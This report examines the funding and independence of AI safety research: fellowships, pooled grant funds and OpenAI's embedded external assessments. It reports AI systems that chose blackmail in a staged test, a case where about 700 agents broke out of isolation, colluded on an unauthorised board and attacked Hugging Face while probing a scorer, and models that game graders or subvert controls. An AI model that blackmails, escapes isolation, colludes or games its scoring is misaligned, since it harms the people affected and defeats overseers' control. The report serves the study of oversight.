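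Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 percent of the time in a text-only version of the test, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so almost as often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so about 80 percent of the time. The researchers had written the story to create a conflict and give the model a means of blackmail, so these percentages do not estimate how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary office. The tests also used models from 2025, which the developers have since replaced.

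The publication of a 96 percent blackmail rate for Anthropic's own model is some evidence that the company lets fellows report bad news. But Anthropic had already disclosed the behaviour in the technical report it released with Claude 4. Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that the later study emphasised that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models. After the first disclosure, Anthropic may have welcomed evidence that competitors' models also resorted to blackmail.

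The study is public, and it covers many developers' models, so the result is unlikely to have come from a quirk in one of them. An outside check would be stronger evidence, because the same team designed all the scenarios. Another group could provide one by writing its own scenarios and giving the models more ways to resolve the conflict peacefully. Anthropic describes the experiment but doesn't name any model or safeguard that it changed as a result. The company's staff already knew about the blackmail and had a strong incentive to test other developers' models, so they might well have done the study without fellows.

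Another fellow worked on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, and developed a way to block a whole class of them after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about this work, calling it a "key component" of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it adopted for models that might help people make dangerous weapons. If so, the fellowship directly affected how the company protects its products, but the claim comes from the company that paid for the work.

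### Open-source circuit tracing

Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built circuit-tracer, free software that helps researchers see some of the steps between a model's input and its answer. Individual units inside a language model are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a substitute for part of the model, called a transcoder, which expresses the same computation through fewer active "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a word or an idea.

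The software then examines one prompt at a time. It holds certain parts of the calculation fixed so that the effects of the features can be added together. To measure how much one feature contributes to another, it multiplies the first feature's activity by the strength of the connection between them. For example, an activity of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 give a contribution of 2. Removing the smallest contributions leaves a diagram called an attribution graph, which shows a possible route from the input to the answer. The researcher can test that route by changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

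Anthropic credits its fellows with introducing this method, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the graphs to earlier papers led by Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who mentored the fellows at Anthropic. The fellows' main contribution was turning the method into convenient software for open models, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which Lindsey and Ameisen co-wrote. For outsiders, who cannot look inside Claude, this software may have been more valuable than another paper about it.

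Other researchers have used the software in several ways. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) uses it to study how a language model recognises security flaws in code. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* adapts the underlying method to models that process images as well as text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls circuit-tracer the open-source reference implementation and tries to reduce the human work needed to label the graphs it produces.

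Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, displays the graphs, and it praised Anthropic in its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, for making the tools public. Neuronpedia (2026) later reported that Hanna had added support for transcoders that researchers at Meta had trained, so the tool was still being updated after the fellowship ended.

Circuit-tracer therefore does best on the third step, use by others. Regular use is also likely to expose programming errors, but it cannot show that the graphs are faithful. A transcoder imitates the original model imperfectly, and a neat diagram can leave out something important. These projects also do not show that anyone has used the tool to decide whether a model is safe to release. The programme's contribution is easier to see here than in the subliminal-learning study, because the fellows worked directly with the people who had developed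 the method. Anthropic's own staff could have released similar software, but they would have had to take time away from other work.

### Cost per paper

Anthropic's published terms allow a rough estimate of what a fellow's paper costs. The estimate is the stipend plus the research budget, divided by 0.8 because about 80 percent of the first cohort produced papers. The second column uses the same rate because there is no separate publication rate for 2026.

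| | First cohort, 2025 | US fellows, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $2,100 × 26 weeks = $54,600 | $3,850 × 17 weeks = $65,450 |
| Research budget | $10,000 × 6 months = $60,000 | $15,000 × 4 months = $60,000 |
| Total per fellow | $114,600 | $125,450 |
| Total divided by 0.8 | $143,250 | about $156,800 |

A paper from the first cohort cost around $143,000. Dividing by 0.8 includes the cost of unsuccessful projects, which is the right way to judge a whole programme, but it also assumes that each successful fellow produced one paper. Two fellows led the subliminal-learning study, and two built circuit-tracer. If every paper had two fellows, the cost per paper would double to $286,500. If some fellows wrote several papers each, it would fall.

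The estimate includes the full research budget, although fellows may have spent less, and some of the money may have returned to Anthropic as payment for the use of its models. But it leaves out benefits, office space, recruitment and Constellation's work.

The biggest omission from this cost estimate is the mentors' time. If a mentor spends four hours a week on a fellow for 26 weeks, and each hour is worth $500, that adds $52,000 per fellow and raises the cost per paper to about $208,000. The weekly hours and hourly value are invented, and the true cost could be higher if mentoring delays an important project inside the company. Mentors' time also limits how far the programme can grow, because funding more stipends does not increase the number of experienced supervisors.

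None of this shows whether the papers were worth the money. If some papers go unused, the cost per useful result is higher than the cost per paper, but nobody can calculate how much higher without knowing how many go unused.

### Where the fellows go

The programme is also a way to recruit staff. Anthropic lists interest in working there full-time as one sign that an applicant is a good fit, and it learns far more about a candidate from four months of joint research than from an interview. More than a third of past fellows have joined the company.

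Supporters of this arrangement can argue that it brings new people into safety research. Someone who would otherwise have stayed in physics or ordinary software engineering learns to run safety experiments and then does so full-time. At the company, that person can work on unreleased models and persuade colleagues to use a finding.

Critics can reply that the company is hiring the people who could best check its claims. Former fellows know how Anthropic's researchers work and where their methods might fail. Once they join the staff, they must protect confidential information and they depend on the company for their salary. Even before then, a fellow who hopes for a job may choose a project that the mentor likes.

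The hiring rate alone does not show which of these views is right. Imagine 100 fellows, of whom 10 would have become independent safety researchers without the programme. Anthropic hires 35 of the 100. The independent field gains ten people if 20 of the other 65 go on to do independent safety research, but loses five if only five do. Anthropic reports that it has supported "many more" fellows into full-time safety work at other organisations, but gives no number and does not separate independent groups from rival developers.

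Some, but not all, of the fellows behind the best-documented projects went on to work at Anthropic. Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, describes Cloud as a machine-learning researcher there. The circuit-tracer paper lists Piotrowski at Anthropic and Hanna at the University of Amsterdam. Hanna has since written another paper with Ameisen, his former mentor.

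## Two pooled funds, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

An Anthropic fellow depends on one company for a stipend, a supervisor and perhaps a next job. In a pooled fund, no single company decides who gets grants, so a researcher whose findings embarrass one donor may still get another grant. Pooling also means that small donors do not need their own reviewers.

Pooling money from several funders reduces the biases particular to each funder, but not the biases they all share. If four funders have an equal say, and their individual biases are unrelated and about equally strong, those biases will typically combine into one half as strong as a single funder's, because the combined bias shrinks with the square root of the number of funders. Four rival companies may disagree about which technical method is most promising, and a pool would even out those differences. But if all four would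 rather not pay for research on whether governments should delay their products, adding a fifth company with the same preference would not change that, though adding a government or a charity might.

Besides choosing the winners, someone has to decide which topics to list before anyone applies and on what terms the winners may publish. These decisions also shape the research.

### The AI Safety Fund

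In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded. The fund started with more than $10 million for outside research, which came from the four companies, two foundations, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Eric Schmidt, who also co-funded OpenAI's Fast Grants. The launch post, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, gives the total but not the companies' share.

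The companies had recently promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. This helps explain why the fund focused mainly on new evaluations and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund, but company staff could advise on the grants from the start. The advisory committee consisted of independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies. Meridian also planned to draw on the "technical and operational expertise" of the Forum's members, according to its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023).

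For the first round, in April 2024, Meridian invited particular researchers instead of holding an open competition. Invitations save time, but they favour people the administrator and its advisers already know. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states that the fund supports research only on deployed versions of models. This rule lets outsiders repeat the experiments on the same models, and grantees do not have to negotiate for secret access, but it rules out tests of unreleased models. Meridian promised to name the first grantees in July 2024 and to put their results on the fund's website.

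The second round was an open competition. In late 2024 the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, pictures or sound produced by AI). In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. The table groups them by their project titles and specialities.

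| Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Biology and laboratory work | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio |
| Computer security | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Groups of interacting AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
| Unsafe or deceptive models | Apollo Research, FAR.AI |

Morgan State proposed to compare how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Such studies measure "uplift", the difference that the AI makes. If 30 of 100 people complete a task without AI and 45 of another 100 complete it with AI, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A benchmark that tests whether a model can solve the task doesn't measure how many people would have completed it without AI. A developer could use the uplift figure to decide which requests its model should refuse.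 But the figure goes out of date when better models appear, and it may not apply to people with more or less skill than the participants.

Apollo Research proposed to build "black box scheming monitors". Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A monitor is a second system that checks for signs of this. A black-box monitor uses only what the AI system writes and does, not its internal activity, so outsiders can develop one without privileged access to a model.

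False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent schemes in one task out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 90 percent of these cases but also flags 1 percent of tasks without scheming. In a million tasks, it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. A developer would need to know the real rates before relying on a monitor. It would also want someone other than Apollo to test the monitor on agents that Apollo had not used to build it.

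Seven of the 11 projects appear to concern biology or computer security. All four companies can agree that they do not want criminals to use their models for biological or computer attacks, so a preference shared by the funders would show up in these subjects. None of the titles concerns a developer's own conduct, such as whether its release decisions follow its published safety policy. Reviewers may not have rejected any such proposal, because the four topics gave researchers little reason to write one. A list of the unsuccessful proposals' subjects would help to show whether they did, but the announcement does not include one. None of the winning titles mentions synthetic content, although it was one of the four topics.

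### The move to the Frontier Model Forum

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. An unofficial copy of a notice from the AI Safety Fund describes this as an advantage because of the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". The claim has some merit, because people who talk to developers every week know which problems are holding them up. OpenAI's Fast Grants probably lost that kind of contact when the company dissolved the Superalignment team.

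But the move weakened the main safeguard of a pooled fund. Although no single company picks the winners, an industry body that the four companies founded now manages the money. It is unclear how much this affected the second round, because the fund asked for proposals under Meridian and announced the winners under the Forum.

Who chooses the projects will matter more for the remaining money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. The page does not mention an outside panel to decide what counts as a bottleneck. Results from a narrow project with a clear customer are more likely to be used, but less likely to show that the customer has misunderstood the problem.

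### The Alignment Project

The second fund, the Alignment Project, has a government body, UK AISI, between the donors and the researchers. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's science charity), Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and four other backers joined, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total.

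UK AISI offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power and advice from its researchers. Companies could also apply, but might receive an investment in return for shares instead of a grant.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first sent a short proposal. UK AISI researchers, called research sponsors, judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to something practical, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to pass on all five counts. Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its plan with a research sponsor. A panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. UK AISI kept the sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to plan.

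The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The overall success rate was at most 7.5 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for OpenAI's Fast Grants, but nearly 60 percent of shortlisted teams won funding. Most of the selection happened in the first stage, before the separate panel saw any applications. UK AISI's own researchers therefore probably had the most influence over the portfolio, and the institute's technical staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

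### What the Alignment Project funded

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good outcome, as in a well-designed auction. Information design is the study of who should know what. One part of the project deals with memory, which a developer can erase in an AI system but an employer cannot erase in an employee. Erasing it could be useful when, for example, one AI system checks another's work, because two systems that don't remember their earlier dealings may find it harder to get into the habit of covering for each other. But a checker with no memory cannot notice a pattern of small violations. A theory could help to work out when erasing memory does more good than harm.

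Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many different parameter settings can do well in training, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. For instance, a model that tells people what they want to hear might score as well as one that works out the truth. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is designed to follow a known probability distribution. If it works as intended, researchers could estimate in advance how likely training is to end in each kind of solution. The team plans to test the method at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions. Even if the mathematics is right, developers will use the method only if it trains models about as quickly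 and as well as existing optimisers.

In another, more abstract Stanford project, Benjamin Van Roy will formulate a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Outsiders are well placed to do this work because other mathematicians can check a proof without access to any company's models, though they would still have to ask whether real training satisfies the proof's assumptions. Van Roy is also part of a second winning project, led by John Duchi, on the data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

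LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received money for a system it calls Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it, which should help it separate facts from opinions.

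It is too early to judge the fund by its findings. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for projects in general. It announced the winners in February 2026, so the longest projects could run into 2028. A count of papers in autumn 2026 would mostly show which teams chose short projects.

The second round has not opened as planned. When the first winners were announced, the British government expected it to open in summer 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, so some of them may be waiting for a round that has no date.

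The delay makes OpenAI's contribution look more valuable. If £27 million paid for 60 projects, the average project cost £450,000, and OpenAI's £5.6 million covered about 12 of them. Without that money, those 12 would probably have had to wait for a second round. Another donor might have funded them, but these teams had already passed an expert review and still needed money. This is better evidence that the contribution made a difference than there is for most grant programmes.

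### Did OpenAI influence the selection?

The dates support OpenAI's claim that its grant did not influence the selection process. UK AISI published its topics in July 2025, closed applications in September and planned to decide in November. OpenAI announced its grant the following February. The two may have discussed the money earlier, but OpenAI could hardly have changed the call for proposals unless it had secretly joined the project more than six months before the announcement.

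However, the existing process may give donors a role. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. A company could score applications without influencing the process in OpenAI's sense, because scoring is part of the process. OpenAI's description of the projects as "already-vetted" suggests that OpenAI did not score them. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined before anyone applied, so they had more opportunity to score applications. UK AISI could resolve the question by publishing which funders scored applications and whether their scores changed which projects received funding.

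The list of topics came from UK AISI. Benjamin Hilton, its head of alignment, and others wrote the posts that present it. The introduction, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, explains that they deliberately chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. In OpenAI's Fast Grants, by contrast, the company listed its own new project first.

Companies could still have influenced the list indirectly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* says that some topics get more detail because the institute or its collaborators have worked on them. It also recommends lists of research ideas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. But applicants could propose other ideas that addressed either of two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Both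 questions rest on the assumption that someone will build powerful AI systems, so a study of whether a company should build one at all would have been a poor fit, even though the institute accepted non-technical proposals.

The advisory board has closer ties to companies. One of its seven members, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the board as leading the project, while the UK AI Security Institute describes it as guiding the "direction and research focus". Neither explains whether the advisers vote on individual grants.

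Another is Zico Kolter, whom the government lists only as a professor and head of department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) appointed him to its board and its safety and security committee in August 2024. After OpenAI reorganised in 2025, he kept his seat on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2025) reported that he also gained "full observation rights" at meetings of the for-profit company's board. The OpenAI Foundation still named him as chair of the safety committee in September 2026. Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, says that he also co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and holds a post at the engineering company Bosch.

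There is no evidence that Kolter favoured OpenAI. His work on the security of AI models makes him an obvious choice as an adviser. His position could also help the grantees, because he chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, and outside researchers rarely have a way to show their findings to someone with authority inside a developer. But OpenAI's statement covers only the influence of its money, not advice from one of its directors, who could affect which kinds of research the project favours even without OpenAI's funding. Both the government and UK AISI should have mentioned his OpenAI post beside his name, especially in the press release that announced OpenAI's grant.

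Bengio has a more direct potential conflict of interest, because he sits on the advisory board and the nonprofit he founded won a grant. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of the selection, so he may not have taken part in the decision, but the announcement of the winners doesn't discuss whether he did. Experts in a small field often know the applicants or have a stake in their work, whether or not any company is involved.

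The publication terms are also somewhat unclear. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the type of project and which funder paid for it, and that they should check the requirements before releasing their results. It expected investors to be more concerned about commercial information than ordinary grant donors. Researchers keep the rights to what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. This could help good methods reach developers quickly, including those that paid into the fund.

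### The multi-agent safety call

In June 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. For example, one firm's purchasing agent might negotiate with another firm's sales agent while a third agent checks the payment. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety tests examine each model separately and could miss problems that arise only in a group.

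The other funders are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charity Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. Schmidt Sciences runs the competition, so researchers send their proposals to a charity rather than to Google DeepMind. On paper, this seems to separate the funder from the selector, as a pool should.

But the funders had already set the question. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three publications inspired the call, each from one of the funders. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that highly capable AI could emerge from a network of specialised agents, none of which would count as AGI on its own. ARIA's publication is about technology that would let agents make secure agreements with one another, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's is about dangers such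 as collusion and conflict between agents.

The call has four topics: realistic test environments, the behaviour of large groups of agents, systems agents use to establish identity and trust, and ways to monitor and control populations of agents. Reviewers first consider whether a proposal engages with this agenda. Applicants can choose the method and the experiment, but a researcher who thinks a single misaligned model is the greater danger would have to look for funding elsewhere. The call also excludes work that advocates specific policies or laws, such as limits on what agents may do.

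Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in the answer, because companies will sell more agents if customers believe the agents can trade safely with strangers. The call could still produce unwelcome results, since it invites researchers to study how groups of agents fail and to attack the systems that agents would rely on to trust each other. For example, a finding that groups become unstable beyond a certain size would be valuable to regulators but awkward for anyone planning to sell millions of agents.

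One selection criterion should also make it harder for the companies to use the money as a cheap substitute for their own product research. Reviewers ask whether a market failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem for commercial reasons. If they apply this strictly, they will turn down work that Google or another company would have paid for anyway, so more of the grants should go to work that would otherwise go unfunded.

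Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to announce the winners in the autumn. Awards of up to $1 million last one or two years. The funders keep some control over projects after selection, because whichever of them pays for a project may add its own conditions. Schmidt Sciences usually funds long projects one year at a time and bases each further payment partly on progress. It does not normally claim rights to the results.

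These pools share many donors. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have paid into both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences has supported both, along with the multi-agent call. A researcher who applies to all three administrators is therefore asking many of the same organisations for money.

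## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI

Researchers with these grants could not have investigated one of the best-known AI safety incidents of 2026, because most of the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records. In July, during an OpenAI computer-security test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI then let a few outsiders in to examine what the agents had done.

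Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation. According to Mother Jones, they first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, hiding the answers better might not have prevented the attack, and similar behaviour could appear in any scored test.

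If all three researchers had spent eight hours on each of the six days doing nothing but reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. This weakens the conclusions about what 700 agents were trying to achieve, which required judgement, more than the message counts, which a simple program can produce.

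The public still seems to have learned a good deal from the investigation that it would not have learned otherwise. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident, so readers could compare it with METR's. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found METR's report astonishing and OpenAI's disappointing, because OpenAI's mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little self-reflection. That is one reader's opinion, and OpenAI may have left some topics to the outsiders on purpose. But few grant programmes allow such a direct comparison between a company's account of an event and an account by outside evaluators.

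In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the evaluators had not verified this.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would carry out longer assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give their staff access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of its training. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments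 of its safety controls.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they all work full-time, that is about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation. They will study subversion, which here means a model's attempts to weaken the alignment or control of itself or its successors. They want to find out whether training gave models an incentive to do this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI was using the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

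The last question affects how much weight the third answer deserves. Finding no subversive reasoning in the records is reassuring only if such reasoning would leave visible signs. Otherwise it is weak evidence, because a model could have subverted its controls without anyone noticing.

Apollo knows OpenAI's models well, which makes it a better investigator. In earlier joint work, the two organisations found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over the user's instructions. This fits METR's view that the Hugging Face agents were interested in the scorer. But Apollo is also slightly less independent, because it has helped OpenAI stress-test training meant to prevent scheming and may now have to assess the results of methods it has worked on.

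METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks and OpenAI's monitoring records. A second assessment, of the monitoring itself, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example.

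Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check OpenAI's own alignment tests instead of testing the models from scratch. It wants to know how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score in a way its developer did not intend. This could be unusually valuable for a short project because a developer uses the same kinds of test on many models. If a test misses deception, models that passed it may be less safe than they looked, and a better version could improve the checks on all later models.

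Goodfire specialises in interpretability and will use its own software to study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to find and fix problems, but Goodfire will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The same post cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI may well use Goodfire's results the most, because Goodfire is producing them for the people who train the models, but they will be less useful to a reader who wants an outside opinion of those people's work.

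The table compares the main terms. "General protocols" means the rules OpenAI has drawn up for all its embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the rules cover the scope of the work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, six people | Two assessments, the first limited to one training run | Six weeks from early December | Pilot collaboration |
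| Subject | Whether models subvert their controls | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | Samples of checkpoints, task records and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals, through Goodfire's software |
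| Payment | OpenAI's general policy is to offer it | No fee; accepts free access and tokens | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI's general policy is to offer it |
| Staff approval | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to | General protocols | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff | General protocols |
| Redaction right | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | General protocols | Intellectual property and other non-public information | General protocols |
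| Publication | Two public reports | Public reporting planned | Public report on released models; full version to OpenAI's safety committee | Some findings, as the work progresses |

### Fees and repeat invitations

METR takes no fee but receives free access and tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce and its staff will not take money from OpenAI for this pilot. OpenAI will supply the computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. Evaluators that refuse fees need donors instead, and some of those donors are foundations whose wealth comes from shares in AI companies.

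OpenAI said in 2025 that its policy was to offer all outside assessors compensation, in cash, model credits or other help with the cost of using its models. Some assessors declined. Neither Apollo, which argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, nor Goodfire can be assumed to be working for free.

Free computing creates a weaker conflict of interest than a fee because Transluce will use it up on the assessment and can't pay salaries with it. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for future access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details. METR's second assessment also needs OpenAI's agreement. Transluce and METR may therefore be writing up their first findings while they negotiate for better access,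 and a harsh report could make those negotiations harder.

Transluce has an Independence and Transparency Policy, and METR has rules on money and confidentiality. Such policies can keep an evaluator from depending on a developer's payments, but the developer can still decline to invite the evaluator back. The best protection may therefore be a rule that guarantees future access whatever the first report contains.

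Transluce employees also need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for outsiders who will see trade secrets, but conflict of interest is the easiest of the three to interpret too broadly. For example, OpenAI could regard a former employee who left in protest as having a conflict, even though that person might know exactly where to look for problems.

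### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

OpenAI can request redactions before Apollo or Transluce publishes. Apollo's terms allow this for confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo found that one training method rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, the best evidence would be examples from the training data, which OpenAI could reasonably call confidential. Apollo could still publish its conclusion, which is the first step of the usefulness test. But without the examples, other researchers could not check whether Apollo had read them correctly, so the finding would not pass the second step.

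The protection for unfavourable findings is worth having, but it will be hard to enforce. An embarrassing discovery inside a company usually rests on information the company has not published. OpenAI could then have both a legitimate and a self-interested reason to remove a paragraph, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason led to the removal. Transluce's terms raise a similar difficulty because they cover "intellectual property and other non-public information", and almost everything an embedded evaluator can learn that an ordinary evaluator cannot is non-public.

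If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can complain first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that process fails, it can also go directly to the committee. The committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, is independent of the company's managers but is part of the foundation that controls the company.

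Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but a second restriction bars it from publishing the results. Suppose OpenAI's tests miss deception in 2 percent of conversations with a released model and in 20 percent with an internal one. Transluce could publish only the first figure. Its report would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it to describe OpenAI's newest technology.

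The restriction could hide the most serious safety problems, because a problem serious enough to prevent a model's release would also prevent publication of the results. ITPro reported that OpenAI recently decided not to release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. If Transluce tested a model like that, the results would remain secret for as long as OpenAI kept the model to itself.

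Similar rules existed before November. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 treated a model's output as confidential if the model was still unreleased on the assessor's proposed publication date. An assessor could test a model before launch and seek approval to publish afterward. This works reasonably well when the model reaches customers a few weeks later, but it does not help when the company keeps the model internal for a year and uses it to write code and help train its successor.

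METR has shown that an evaluator can publish more than this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved the non-public information that it could disclose. The public report drew on METR's tests of the shared models. The companies could therefore still withhold their secrets, but there was no general ban on publishing results from internal models.

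The rule on conversations with employees is more unusual. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week in October, Apollo could check the monitoring records and report the gap if it found one. If the records were missing or ambiguous, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

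Such a rule is reasonable because employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes know only part of the story. An attestation, unlike a casual remark, also commits the company to a statement that somebody can later prove false. The rule works worst for facts that leave no record. A log may show that a monitor was off, but it probably won't show an engineer's impression that managers discouraged questions about it. OpenAI could decline to attest to that impression simply because it cannot verify it, and the public would never learn what the engineer said.

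OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can speak with freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager would therefore have to let the company know they wanted to talk. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that there is a process for obtaining company statements about what assessors learn informally.

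### The right to explain what is missing

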